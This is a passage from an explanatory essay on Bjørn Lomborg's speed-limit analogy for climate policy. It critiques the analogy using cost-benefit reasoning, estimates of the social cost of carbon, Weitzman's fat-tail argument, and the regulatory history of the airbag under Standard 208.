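# The speed-limit analogy in climate policy: how appeals to future technology can delay binding rules

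## The speed-limit analogy: what it says and who uses it

The speed-limit analogy is an argument about how fast the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions. The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg has made it in several forms since 2007. He compares deep, early emission cuts to a speed limit of five miles per hour. Such a limit would nearly end road deaths, but no country would adopt it because traffic that slow would ruin the economy. Lomborg concludes that governments should set modest emission limits and put most of their effort into research that makes clean energy cheap. The analogy is part of a wider dispute about how strict the law should be now if better technology may solve a problem later.

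### The 2007 column

The fullest version of the analogy appeared in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* on 28 November 2007. The date comes from *Bjorn Lomborg* (2007), a hostile reply that the climate blog DeSmog posted the same day. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, keeps the text online as *Lesson for dealing with climate change found in lower speed limits*.

Lomborg accepts that climate change is real and man-made, that it will cause significant problems, and that immediate, drastic cuts in emissions could avoid much of the damage. He still thinks such cuts would be "one of the worst things we could do", and he explains why by comparing them to a drastic cut in speed limits. Traffic accidents, he writes, injure 50 million people a year, kill more than 1.2 million, nine in ten of them in poor countries, and cause $512 billion in damage. The world could solve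 the problem overnight by lowering the speed limit everywhere to 5 mph. Lomborg says nobody will do this, because fast vehicles play a part in every aspect of modern life and their benefits "vastly outweigh the costs". He describes a world limited to 5 mph as "a world gone medieval".

He then applies the same reasoning to fossil fuels. By his 2007 figure, global warming will cause problems worth about half a percent of world GDP, which he weighs against the cheap light, heat, food and travel that fossil fuels provide. He adds that two and a half billion of the poorest people still cook and heat with wood, waste and dung, and that the smoke kills about 1.3 million of them a year. He argues that better access to fossil fuels would save many of those lives, so cutting fossil fuel use early and drastically would hurt the people least able to cope.

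Lomborg writes that most countries have strict speed limits and that more people would die without them. But countries also stop well short of the safest limit. Lowering the average limit in Western Europe by a few miles per hour would save 10,000 lives a year, yet governments don't do it. He thinks voters could have the same kind of sensible argument about a carbon tax of $2 or even $14 a ton, but he calls a tax of $100 or $150 "simply unreasonable". Once people see that speed limits won't fall much further, he argues, they look for "other and smarter ways" to save lives, such as air bags, seat belts, motorcycle helmets, better highways and safer streets.

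In his analogy, the climate equivalent of the air bag is research, and he proposes that every nation spend 0.05% of its GDP on energy technologies that emit no carbon. He includes solar, wind, "clean fossil fuels" and energy conservation. He says this would multiply the world's research budget by ten, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for rich countries.

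### Rules, prices and technology

A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty, such as an emission cap, a product standard or a speed limit. A voluntary measure has no penalty, as when a company pledges to cut its emissions or a government announces a target that no court will enforce. A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide, which a government can impose through a tax or a market in emission permits. A carbon tax is a binding rule, even though each firm can decide how much to emit and pay for. So the $14 that Lomborg would discuss and the $100 that he rules out are the same policy at different rates.

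A near-term measure changes emissions within a few years using existing means, such as insulating houses or closing a coal plant. Research into a new reactor may be worthwhile, but it is not a near-term measure because emissions fall only after someone has designed, built and sold the reactor.

Technological optimism is the expectation that future inventions will solve or largely solve a problem such as climate change. The technology-first position is the policy view that governments should mainly make clean energy cheap through research, and impose few or mild mandates until it is. People can hold the first without the second. An engineer may expect cheap fusion power within decades and still want an emission cap today in case fusion comes late.

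The technology-first position also includes a fair amount of pessimism about the technology already on sale. In *Technology, not talks will save the planet*, Lomborg (2009) complained that lobbyists and credulous journalists had presented alternative energy as far more ready for wide use than it was. He was optimistic about what well-funded research would produce later.

### Lomborg and his reception

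Lomborg is a political scientist, not a climate scientist or a trained economist. In *Situating Bjørn Lomborg in the History of Climate Politics*, the historians Olsen and Andersen (2025) write that he has a doctorate in game theory and became famous in 2001 with *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, which claimed that most environmental trends were far better than campaigners said. Leading scientific journals published rebuttals, and the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson accused him of willful ignorance. Denmark's scientific authorities ruled that the book lacked scientific credibility, but the Danish science ministry set aside the ruling at the end of 2003.

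Lomborg later founded the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that asks economists to rank the world's problems by how much good a given sum of money would do. In the first ranking, in 2004, they put climate change last. The Danish government funded the center until 2012, and since then its money has come mostly from private donors. Lomborg is most popular among American conservatives, but Bill Gates and the economist Larry Summers both endorsed his latest book.

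Olsen and Andersen trace Lomborg's climate views mainly to two economists. He follows William Nordhaus in weighing costs against benefits and in preferring a carbon tax that starts low and rises slowly. He took from Thomas Schelling an interest in state-funded research and the idea that growth protects poor countries better than emission cuts do. Unlike the free-market optimists of the 1980s, who opposed state intervention, Lomborg wants governments to pay for the research, because private laboratories look only about five years ahead.

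Lomborg's numbers remain in dispute. Bob Ward of the Grantham Research Institute, a climate policy centre at the London School of Economics, has followed them for years. In *A closer examination of the fantastical numbers in Bjorn Lomborg’s new book*, Ward (2020) accused Lomborg of using outdated, concocted and misinterpreted figures on the cost of climate action.

### How the analogy changed

By January 2008 Lomborg was using the speed limit to represent a limit on warming instead. A United Nations conference in Bali had just ended in a quarrel over whether to hold warming to 2°C, and he attacked that target in a column for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion articles to newspapers around the world. He wrote that choosing a temperature limit is like choosing how many people should die on the roads. Science cannot give a "correct" number of deaths, he argued, and although the ideal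 number is zero, reaching it would require a limit of walking speed. He cited a model in which the 2°C target would cost $84 trillion and bring benefits worth a seventh of that.

The same column repeated the research proposal, putting its cost at $25 billion a year and expressing hope for reasonably priced alternatives within 20 to 40 years. If $25 billion was a tenfold increase, the world was then spending about $2.5 billion a year. But the traffic comparison no longer included air bags and seat belts, and nothing left in it supported the research.

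In March 2010 the Taipei Times printed a version of the analogy with a limit of 5 kilometres per hour, or about 3 mph. Lomborg was answering people who say that no price is too high to prevent a catastrophe. He wrote that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $7 worth of damage, so paying more than $7 to avoid a tonne would be "economically indefensible". Economists call the estimated damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne the social cost of carbon. Lomborg used the speed limit and anti-terrorism spending to show that people already turn down solutions that cost more than they save. The column contains no research proposal.

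A decade later, Lomborg used the analogy against the slogan "follow the science". In *Renewable Optimism*, an article adapted from his 2020 book *False Alarm*, he imagines politicians asking scientists how to cut America's 40,000 yearly road deaths to zero. One good answer would be a national speed limit of 3 mph. That would not mean the country should adopt the limit, because the scientists would only have said what zero deaths would require. Lomborg thinks the supposed 2030 deadline for transforming the economy arose in the same way, with politicians asking what an almost impossible temperature target would require and then presenting the answer as an instruction.

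He repeated the point in 2024, first in *The Wall Street Journal* and then in the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer, in a column titled *Do not blindly ‘follow the science’* (2024). He wrote that voters would laugh at a politician who invoked science for a 3 mph limit. The sensible course, he argued, "as we do with traffic", is to adapt to the climate in the short term and fund green energy research for the long term. He again appealed to technology, but left out the safety devices that had earlier made the claim somewhat more concrete.

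Between 2007 and 2024, the climate policy in the comparison went from early and drastic emissions cuts to a quick end to all fossil fuel use. Lomborg quoted an estimate that such an end would kill six billion people within a year. Ward traced the estimate to a newspaper opinion piece by the chair of a group that campaigns against climate policy. He also pointed out that Just Stop Oil, the protest group whose slogan Lomborg had taken literally, was asking for an end to new oil and gas development in the North Sea.

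Lomborg's estimate of the harm also rose. In 2007 he put it at half a percent of GDP, while *False Alarm* puts it at just under 4% by the end of the century. His Hoover Institution essay, *Climate Change Is Not an Apocalyptic Threat*, attributes a figure of about 3% to Nordhaus's models. The comparison is loose because the 2007 figure has no date attached. Still, if the right speed limit depends on how many people die, a harm several times larger should justify a noticeably stricter limit, but the outline of his advice has stayed much the same.

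### Other users, and the argument in 2025 and 2026

American conservatives quickly took up the analogy from Lomborg's 2007 book *Cool It*. The columnist George Will used it in *Newsweek*, in a passage that First Things' *Dollars and Sense of Global Warming* quotes at length. Will added that a world moving at 5 mph would be trillions of dollars poorer, and that the lost food, medicine and clean water would kill many times the 1.2 million people whom the limit had saved. He wanted the money to go to fighting AIDS and unsafe drinking water. Steven Hayward made the same comparison in *National Review*, including the mention of air bags and seat belts. The John Locke Foundation, a think tank in North Carolina, quoted Hayward with approval as a lesson about trade-offs. The commentator Kerby Anderson (2024) used the 3 mph version in *Net-Zero Emissions* to argue against the American goal of net-zero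 emissions by 2050.

In 2025 and 2026, the same reasoning appeared with other illustrations. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said that "everything in life involves trade-offs" in a 2025 speech reproduced in Bryce's *Chris Wright*. In a 2026 radio interview, which Chicago's Morning Answer summarises in *Bjorn Lomborg*, Lomborg said that Los Angeles had cut its smog by developing the catalytic converter, a fairly cheap device that removes most of the pollution from a car's exhaust, rather than by banning cars. He wants advanced nuclear reactors, and eventually fusion, to do the same for the climate. His *Los Angeles Times* article of that year, *Why the global retreat from climate alarmism is a good thing*, also leaves out the speed limit and contrasts innovation with "fear-driven restrictions".

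Lomborg most recently stated this position after the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, collapsed on 22 November 2026. The European Union had refused a final text it considered too weak on fossil fuels. Hartung (2026) reports in *Lomborg jubler over klima-kollaps* that Lomborg called the failure a fantastic thing for the world. He told the Danish newspaper *B.T.* that no negotiation can work if every country has to agree to something that will harm it. He argued that everyone will switch to green energy if research makes it cheaper than fossil fuels, so the answer is technology and innovation, not forcing people to do what they do not want to do. The next day, *Lomborg kalder sammenbrud på klimatopmøde godt nyt* (From, 2026) summarized his advice as fewer targets and more research.

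### The argument in steps

Lomborg accepts some rules, though critics sometimes read him as opposing them all. His column accepts existing speed limits and a low carbon tax, so DeSmog was wrong about it in 2007 when it wrote that research was his "only idea" and that he wanted the world to go on as before. *False Alarm* recommends five policies, according to Olsen and Andersen, and the first is a modest carbon tax that rises over time. The others are research, adaptation, economic growth and work on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate, for instance by reflecting some sunlight back into space). He also favours stronger regulation of floodplains. He resists strict rules introduced before cheap technology is available. Lomborg (2025) wrote that rich countries cut pollution "through technological advances and then through regulation". His language in *B.T.* a year later was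 harsher, and he did not mention a carbon tax.

With those allowances, the 2007 argument runs as follows:

1. Road traffic and fossil fuels both bring very large benefits and both do serious harm.
2. In each case a strict enough limit would remove nearly all the harm, using means that already exist.
3. A limit that strict would cost far more than the harm it prevented.
4. So the fact that people cause a harm and could stop it does not settle how strict the limit should be. Somebody has to weigh the costs against the benefits.
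5. On the roads, that weighing leads to moderate limits, and safety technology then saves further lives at low cost.
6. Deep, early emission cuts resemble the 5 mph limit, and research on clean energy resembles the air bag.
7. Therefore climate policy should keep its rules mild for now and put its main effort into research.

The first four steps amount to the claim that every climate policy has trade-offs, and the last three to the claim that technology should come before stringent rules. Most later versions of the analogy support only the first claim, and Lomborg then presents the second as though it followed from the first.

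The second claim does not follow from steps 1 to 4. An economist who thinks that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $150 worth of damage can accept all four and still ask for the tax that Lomborg calls unreasonable. The second claim needs its own evidence about what near-term measures cost, how much damage they avoid, and whether the cheap technology will be developed if nobody requires it. Reasons unrelated to speed limits can also support it, such as Lomborg's remark in *B.T.* that countries will not sign agreements that hurt them.

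## What the analogy proves about trade-offs, and where climate differs from traffic

The first half of Lomborg's argument mostly holds up. Every country with roads accepts deaths that a lower speed limit would prevent. Anyone who says that no sacrifice is too great for a stable climate has to explain why the same rule does not apply to preventing road deaths.

Lomborg is also right that science cannot determine the target. In the 2024 column that the Inquirer printed, he adds that the cost of cutting emissions is a matter for economists and that the decision is for democracies to make. A campaigner for very strict climate policy could agree with all of this.

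His claim about existing speed limits is weaker, because a society's acceptance of a risk doesn't show that it has weighed the risk well. In the 2007 text at the Fraser Institute, he credits "a reasoned discussion" for Western Europe's decision not to lower its limits further. That may be the reason, but limits may also stay where they are out of habit, or because drivers are better organised than future crash victims.

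### The extreme and the margin

In its 2007 rebuttal, DeSmog conceded that Lomborg "may be on to something" about lower speed limits, since they would save energy as well as lives. But it complained that he had taken the idea to an absurd extreme and then dismissed the extreme. That complaint is sound. Rejecting a 5 mph limit shows only that the best limit is higher, which leaves open whether a motorway limit of 130 km/h is better than none.

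Economists judge how strict a rule should be by considering one step at a time. The marginal cost is the added burden of making the rule slightly stricter, and the marginal benefit is the additional harm this prevents. Lowering a limit from 10 mph to 5 mph doubles journey times and saves few lives, because few people die in crashes at 10 mph. A 130 km/h limit on a road without one adds a few minutes to some drivers' journeys and prevents some of the most violent crashes. Further tightening makes sense until the marginal cost of the next step exceeds its marginal benefit.

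Climate economists use the same rule. Nordhaus's DICE model of the economy and the climate calculates the emissions path on which the cost of avoiding one more tonne of CO2 equals the damage from that tonne, as *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* explains.

Suppose a country can cut its emissions in three equal steps, which cost $10, $60 and $400 per tonne, and each tonne emitted does $100 of damage. The first two steps are worth taking and the third is not. The average cost of all three is $157 per tonne, so anyone who judges them as a single package will reject them all, including the two-thirds of the cuts that are worth making.

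In his Hoover essay, Lomborg draws on two 2023 papers to argue that reaching net zero by 2050 would return only 17 cents for each dollar spent over the century. Even if he is right that the full package costs more than it returns, individual measures such as closing a coal plant or insulating a house could still be worth the money.

Few real proposals resemble a 5 mph limit. An immediate end to all fossil fuel use would, but Ward pointed out that even Just Stop Oil was not asking for that. Net zero by 2050 comes closer, but it gives countries decades to replace their equipment, while drivers must obey a new speed limit as soon as it takes effect.

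Lomborg's best reply is that he has done the marginal sums too. The Hoover essay uses Nordhaus's model to compare three futures, counting climate damage and policy costs together over several centuries:

- With no climate policy, the total is $140 trillion.
- With a moderate, slowly rising carbon tax that holds warming to 3.75°C in 2100, it is $122 trillion.
- With taxes high enough to hold warming to 2.15°C, it is $391 trillion.

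This is a proper argument against a strict target, but it depends on the model rather than the speed-limit analogy. *Calculating Climate Costs*, The Bulwark's review of *False Alarm*, called sums over 500 years "nonsense on stilts". The reviewer, who thinks Lomborg concedes too much to environmentalists, added that the gap between no policy and Lomborg's best policy is well within the margin of error.

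The review also mentions that Lomborg's preferred path includes a carbon tax of $2.40 per gallon of gasoline. That is roughly $270 per tonne of carbon dioxide, far above the $100 to $150 he called unreasonable in 2007. Because he wants the tax to rise slowly, $2.40 is presumably a rate for later decades. Even so, a tax he once compared to a 5 mph limit now falls within the range he recommends, so the dispute is partly about timing.

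### Carbon dioxide accumulates

When traffic slows down, deaths fall the same day. A government that has set the limit too high can lower it next year, and last year's speeding won't make next year's roads more dangerous.

Carbon dioxide differs because much of it stays in the air for a very long time, so warming depends more on total emissions to date than on this year's emissions. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* describes greenhouse gases as building up in the atmosphere and raising the temperature after some delay. The economist Rick van der Ploeg writes in slides hosted by the Dutch physics magazine NTVN that "what matters is cumulative emissions".

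One of the argument's premises therefore fails as stated. A strict enough speed limit would end nearly all road deaths overnight, but no emission limit could do the same for climate damage, because past emissions have already warmed the planet. Lomborg himself writes that past emissions will cause some future warming, which is one of his reasons for wanting more adaptation.

Accumulation also makes delay more harmful. If a country puts off a lower speed limit for ten years, it loses the lives that the limit would have saved in those years. If the world puts off emission cuts for ten years, it also makes every later decade warmer, unless someone removes the extra carbon dioxide from the air. It can also become too late to stay within a temperature target, whereas a country can adopt a goal of zero road deaths in any year. Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) described a temporary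 breach of the 1.5°C limit as "inevitable".

Lomborg has a good answer here, because the social cost of carbon already includes the damage a tonne does for as long as it affects the climate, and DICE models the build-up. The climate's slow response even helps his case in one respect, since a drastic cut today would bring little relief for decades, whereas a 5 mph limit would start saving lives at once.

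The accumulation of emissions undermines the traffic comparison's reassuring suggestion that people can try a moderate rule for a while and tighten it later without permanent loss. It doesn't refute the method of weighing costs against benefits.

### Who benefits and who is harmed

A driver who accepts some risk of a crash also gets to work sooner. Risk and benefit don't always fall on the same people, since pedestrians face danger from other people's cars, and by Lomborg's own figures nine in ten road deaths happen in poor countries. But the people who set a country's speed limit mostly live there, use its roads and answer to its voters.

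Emissions spread harm much more widely than road accidents do. Someone born in Bangladesh in 2060 will bear some of the damage from petrol that Americans burned in 2007, despite having had no vote on it and benefiting much less from it. When Lomborg says that democracies should settle the trade-off, he leaves open how they should weigh the interests of people in other countries and future generations.

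DeSmog overstated the difference between traffic and climate when it wrote that people can avoid dangerous intersections but not climate change. Many people can't avoid dangerous roads, and money buys protection against heat and floods. But the people most exposed to climate damage often have the least money.

Lomborg's reply starts from that same fact. In the Hoover essay, he compares the Netherlands, which built dams and storm barriers after a flood in 1953, with Bangladesh, which is also low-lying but was too poor to do so. If Bangladesh keeps growing, he expects it to have comparable defences by the end of the century. He follows Schelling here, and thinks the benefits of growth will probably outweigh the harm from the extra emissions.

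Poor countries can use the wealth they gain from fossil fuels to protect themselves from climate damage, which is a strong argument against forcing them to cut emissions quickly. It is a much weaker excuse for emissions in rich countries, because the wealth Americans gain from burning petrol doesn't pay for sea walls in Bangladesh. A cost-benefit analysis can show that the winners gain more than the losers lose even if the winners never compensate the losers. Lomborg wants rich countries to spend more on nutrition and tuberculosis, but a mild emission rule doesn't require them to.

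### Worst cases

Road deaths are terrible but predictable. They come from a very large number of separate crashes, so the yearly total changes slowly, and no single crash can kill a tenth of humanity. Climate damage has a central estimate but also a small chance of being far worse. DeSmog made this point when it wrote that climate change, unlike traffic, might make the world uninhabitable.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman turned this worry into a formal argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He began with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He pooled 22 published studies and estimated roughly a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. Then he allowed for thawing soils, which release more greenhouse gas as the planet warms.

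That addition matters much more at the top of the range. Without feedbacks, a doubling of CO₂ would warm the planet by 1.2°C. With feedbacks of strength *g*, the warming becomes 1.2 / (1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.6, the warming is 3°C, and adding Weitzman's 0.067 for thawing soils raises it to 3.6°C. If *g* is 0.828, the warming is 7°C, and adding the same 0.067 raises it to about 11.5°C.

Weitzman estimated that if the world tightened its climate policies only gradually, there would be a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

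A distribution like this has a fat tail, meaning the probability of an extreme outcome shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid here because nobody has observed a world 10°C warmer and the available data can't rule one out. He then added the standard assumption that the harm from losing another dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, the fat tail and this assumption make the expected loss infinite, a result he named the dismal theorem.

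Someone has to put a value on avoiding the end of civilisation to get a usable answer, and the conclusion depends heavily on that value. Weitzman thought climate policy should work more like catastrophe insurance than ordinary saving.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem depends on very particular assumptions. A fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite, because the result also depends on how strongly society dislikes risk. In a simplified version from Nordhaus's *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), α measures that dislike, and *k* is smaller when the tail is fatter. The expected loss is finite only if *k* + 2 is greater than α, so it is finite when α = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5 but infinite when α = 3.5 and *k* = 1.

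Nordhaus also imagined an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. The welfare assumption behind the theorem implies that the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion, which he considered unrealistic. He found "no loaded gun" when he looked for evidence that the theorem applies in practice. Evidence from ancient climates puts a ceiling, though a fairly high one, on climate sensitivity, and the distribution of past collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply either.

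The two economists disagreed less than this suggests. Nordhaus accepted that extreme outcomes can strongly affect the best policy even when the expected loss is finite. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic idea about catastrophic risk than to its technical form. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem on three climate-economy models and found no support for it in two, but some in the third at low discount rates. They also analyzed published estimates and could not reject the theorem.

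The UN climate panel, the IPCC, put the likely range of climate sensitivity at 2 to 4.5°C in 2007 and had narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C by 2021, as *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reports. "Likely" means a probability of about two-thirds, so extreme values are still possible. Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action*, found that the narrower range, taken at face value, weakens the case for action. But a policymaker who combines the new evidence with earlier beliefs may reasonably end up wanting more action.

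In a 2010 Taipei Times article, Lomborg agreed that no price would be too high if civilisation really were at stake. He then considered a five-metre sea-level rise, which he described as more than twice what is probably physically possible. He wrote that it would affect about 400 million people and force 15 million to move, but that adapting to it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He also warned that panic itself harms people, writing that biofuel requirements had raised food prices and pushed some 30 million poor people into malnutrition.

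The biofuel example is fair and shows that a bad policy can do serious harm. The sea-level example covers only one kind of damage, while Weitzman was concerned about a world so hot that nobody can list the damage in advance. A small chance of that justifies spending more than the central estimate suggests, though not an unlimited amount, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average yearly loss from fires.

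### What a tonne of carbon dioxide costs

Whether a climate rule resembles a 5 mph limit or an ordinary one depends largely on the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by emitting one more tonne. *Global externalities from avoided emissions in the Costa Rican cattle sector* explains that, in Nordhaus's approach, a cut is worthwhile if it costs less per tonne than the damage it avoids. A carbon tax of $100 per tonne is absurd if a tonne does $7 of damage, but too low if it does $185.

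In 2007 Lomborg was willing to discuss a tax of $2 to $14 a ton, and in 2010 he put the damage at $7 a ton. Nordhaus's model later gave $31 in 2010 dollars, according to The Week's *The deadly hidden risks within the most prominent economic model*. American governments have used figures from $42 under Obama to $190 under Biden, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*.

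*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* arrived at a preferred average of $185, with a 5% to 95% range of $44 to $413. The US figure at the time was $51. The paper updated the climate science, damage estimates, population and income projections, and discounting all at once.

Estimates in the wider literature are lower on average but vary widely. *Meta-emulation* (Tol, 2025) collects 14,152 estimates from 446 papers and reports them per tonne of carbon, which makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. After conversion to match the other figures, the mean is about $109 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the most common values lie between $20 and $27. About 1% of the estimates imply that emissions do more good than harm.

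*Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, a companion paper by Tol (2025), gives a central estimate of $200 to $250 per tonne of carbon, or $55 to $68 per tonne of carbon dioxide. (The abstract gives the carbon dioxide figure as $700 to $900 because it multiplies by the conversion factor instead of dividing.) Tol finds that estimates have been rising, and that publication and citation habits may have pushed them up. In *Meta-emulation*, he finds a downward bias, because the modellers' assumptions give the future less weight than surveyed experts do.

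Some analysts still defend very low values. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, reran a model the Biden administration had used, with assumptions it considers more reasonable. The cost fell substantially and could turn negative.

The most awkward change for Lomborg came from Nordhaus, the economist he relies on most. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) updated the DICE model and reported a major increase in the social cost of carbon, a lower cost of reaching 2°C, and a significantly lower optimal level of warming. Mirova's summary of the same title gives that level as 2.6°C in 2100. Lomborg's Hoover essay, published the same year, still recommended 3.75°C.

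Other economists think even the revised model starts from the wrong assumptions. Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the World Bank, told The Intercept that Nordhaus's projections were "wildly wrong".

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future damage when they compare it with money today. The same $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $8 today at a rate of 5%, $52 at 3%, and $138 at 2%.

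Economists usually build the rate from two parts, using a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = δ + η × *g*

Here δ is impatience, or how much less people's welfare counts just because they live later, and *g* is now the growth rate of consumption per person. η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. If δ is 1%, η is 1 and consumption grows by 1% a year, the discount rate is 2%.

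The second part reflects Lomborg's point that later generations will probably be richer than today's. The first part is mostly an ethical judgment. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, the British economist Nicholas Stern argued for almost no impatience, with a yearly weight of 0.999, while DICE used 0.985. A person's welfare a century from now would count for 90% as much as the same welfare today under Stern's choice, and 22% as much under the DICE choice.

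In The Daily Climate's *Key climate cost metric gets the axe*, Max Sarinsky of the Institute for Policy Integrity objected that calling for a high discount rate amounts to giving "virtually no weight to our grandchildren". That criticism is fair for a high δ but less fair for a high η, which reflects the view that poor people today should not make large sacrifices for rich people later. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* cites a survey of experts in which the median discount rate was 2%, below the 3% and 5% that US officials had also used.

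Tol found that, across the literature, raising the assumed rate of impatience by one percentage point lowers the median estimate by about $18 per tonne of carbon dioxide and estimates near the top of the range by about $90.

The damage function, which estimates the income lost at each level of warming, is the other big source of disagreement. DICE long used a curve in which damage rises with the square of the temperature. Weitzman found its losses at high temperatures implausibly low and suggested adding a steeper term, so that 6°C of warming would destroy half of the world's output. Nobody has data from a world 6°C warmer, so the choice of curve is partly a judgement.

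Estimates of climate damage also depend on what modellers count. *The mortality cost of carbon* added deaths from heat and cold to the 2016 version of DICE and changed nothing else, including the discount rates, so that any change in the result would come from the deaths. In November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner pointed out in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* that projections usually shift every day's temperature by the average yearly warming, although seasons warm at different rates. Correcting this increased the estimated loss of economic growth around mid-century by about 16%.

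### One measure at several prices

Suppose a city can replace its old gas boilers with electric heat pumps. Over their lifetime the pumps would cost $60 million more than new boilers and prevent one million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so each avoided tonne costs $60. The table ignores inflation and any benefit from cleaner air.

| Value used | Damage per tonne | Damage avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
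| Lomborg in the Taipei Times, 2010 | $7 | $7 million | loss of $53 million |
| Highest tax Lomborg would discuss in 2007 | $14 | $14 million | loss of $46 million |
| US government before the Biden revision | $51 | $51 million | loss of $9 million |
| Tol, central estimate, 2025 | $55 to $68 | $55 to $68 million | between a loss of $5 million and a gain of $8 million |
| *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* | $185 | $185 million | gain of $125 million |
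| US government under Biden | $190 | $190 million | gain of $130 million |

The heat pumps are the same in every row, so whether a mayor should buy them depends on the estimated damage from a tonne of emissions, and the speed-limit analogy offers no way to choose that estimate. At $7 a tonne, buying them wastes money, and Lomborg would be right to object. At $185, refusing to buy them allows three times as much damage as it would cost to prevent. Even people who accept that higher average can't be certain the purchase is worthwhile, because the range runs from $44 to $413 and the heat pumps would cost more than the damage they prevent at the bottom of it.

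President Trump has since ended federal use of the social cost of carbon, which his administration called too uncertain and logically flawed, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*. Agencies now leave climate damage out of their calculations unless the law requires them to include it. Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reported that the Environmental Protection Agency put no dollar value on climate damage when it proposed to scrap carbon limits for power plants.

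In February 2026 the EPA repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its main analysis showed $1.3 trillion in savings against almost $1.5 trillion in costs, even though it left out climate and health damage, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*. Under a scenario with lower fuel prices, the same analysis showed a net saving of $250 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) put the net cost to Americans at more than $700 billion over about 25 years.

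Uncertainty is a poor reason to leave the damage out of a cost-benefit analysis. Omitting it has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is lower than any figure Lomborg has proposed.

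## How road deaths were reduced: rules, technology, or both

In his 2007 column, Lomborg treats seat belts, air bags and motorcycle helmets as a smarter alternative to ever lower speed limits, and as a model for climate policy that puts research before strict rules. He doesn't deny that governments played a role, but the air bag fits his model badly because American regulators proposed requiring automatic crash protection before any carmaker sold it. Carmakers replied that it wasn't ready, and the dispute lasted more than twenty years.

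### The air bag and Standard 208

In 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars, after a Senate committee concluded that voluntary standards had "largely failed". The first version of Standard 208, in 1967, required carmakers to fit seat belts, but most people didn't wear them. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of the air bag, reports that in 1970 the head of the new safety agency, now called NHTSA, said 20 to 30% of Americans wore a lap belt and about 4% a shoulder belt. Albaum had been an insurance executive, and a safety institute that campaigned for air bags supported the book. He admits his bias and reports the carmakers' case at length.

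The agency wanted cars to have "passive restraints", which protect occupants without requiring them to do anything. The two kinds were air bags and automatic seat belts, which were fixed to the door and closed around the occupant. In 1969 the agency suggested requiring passive restraints from January 1972. The following spring it moved the date to 1973 and wrote that any avoidable delay beyond that would be "unconscionable".

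The carmakers replied that the technology was promising but unfinished. Ford described the air bag as "still in its infancy" and thought it might need further invention. When a Ford engineer tried to demonstrate one outside a public meeting in 1969, it failed to inflate. General Motors was keener, and in June 1970 it offered a timetable that would have made air bags standard in all its cars by the autumn of 1974. But in one of its engineers' tests, the inflating bag had thrown back a dummy the size of a six-year-old with lethal force.

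In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca took their complaints to President Nixon. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that the president told him to have the transportation secretary stop the rule. In August 1971 another aide reported that the heads of the big carmakers all agreed that passive restraints "will be desirable when the technology has been developed", and that the technology to make and install air bags did not yet exist.

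The government postponed the deadline to August 1975. Until then, carmakers could instead fit an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Nobody had studied whether the interlock would work. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned any requirement to install one.

Justice Byron White, writing for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), counted about 60 official notices on the passive-restraint rule. By 1976 the reason for delay had changed. Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints technically and economically feasible, but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it. He proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars. His successor thought the trial unnecessary and in 1977 ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and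 in all cars from 1984. NHTSA estimated that the restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

The Reagan administration delayed the rule and then cancelled it in 1981. NHTSA still considered air bags sound, but it objected that carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and that owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The country would then spend about $1 billion for very little added safety.

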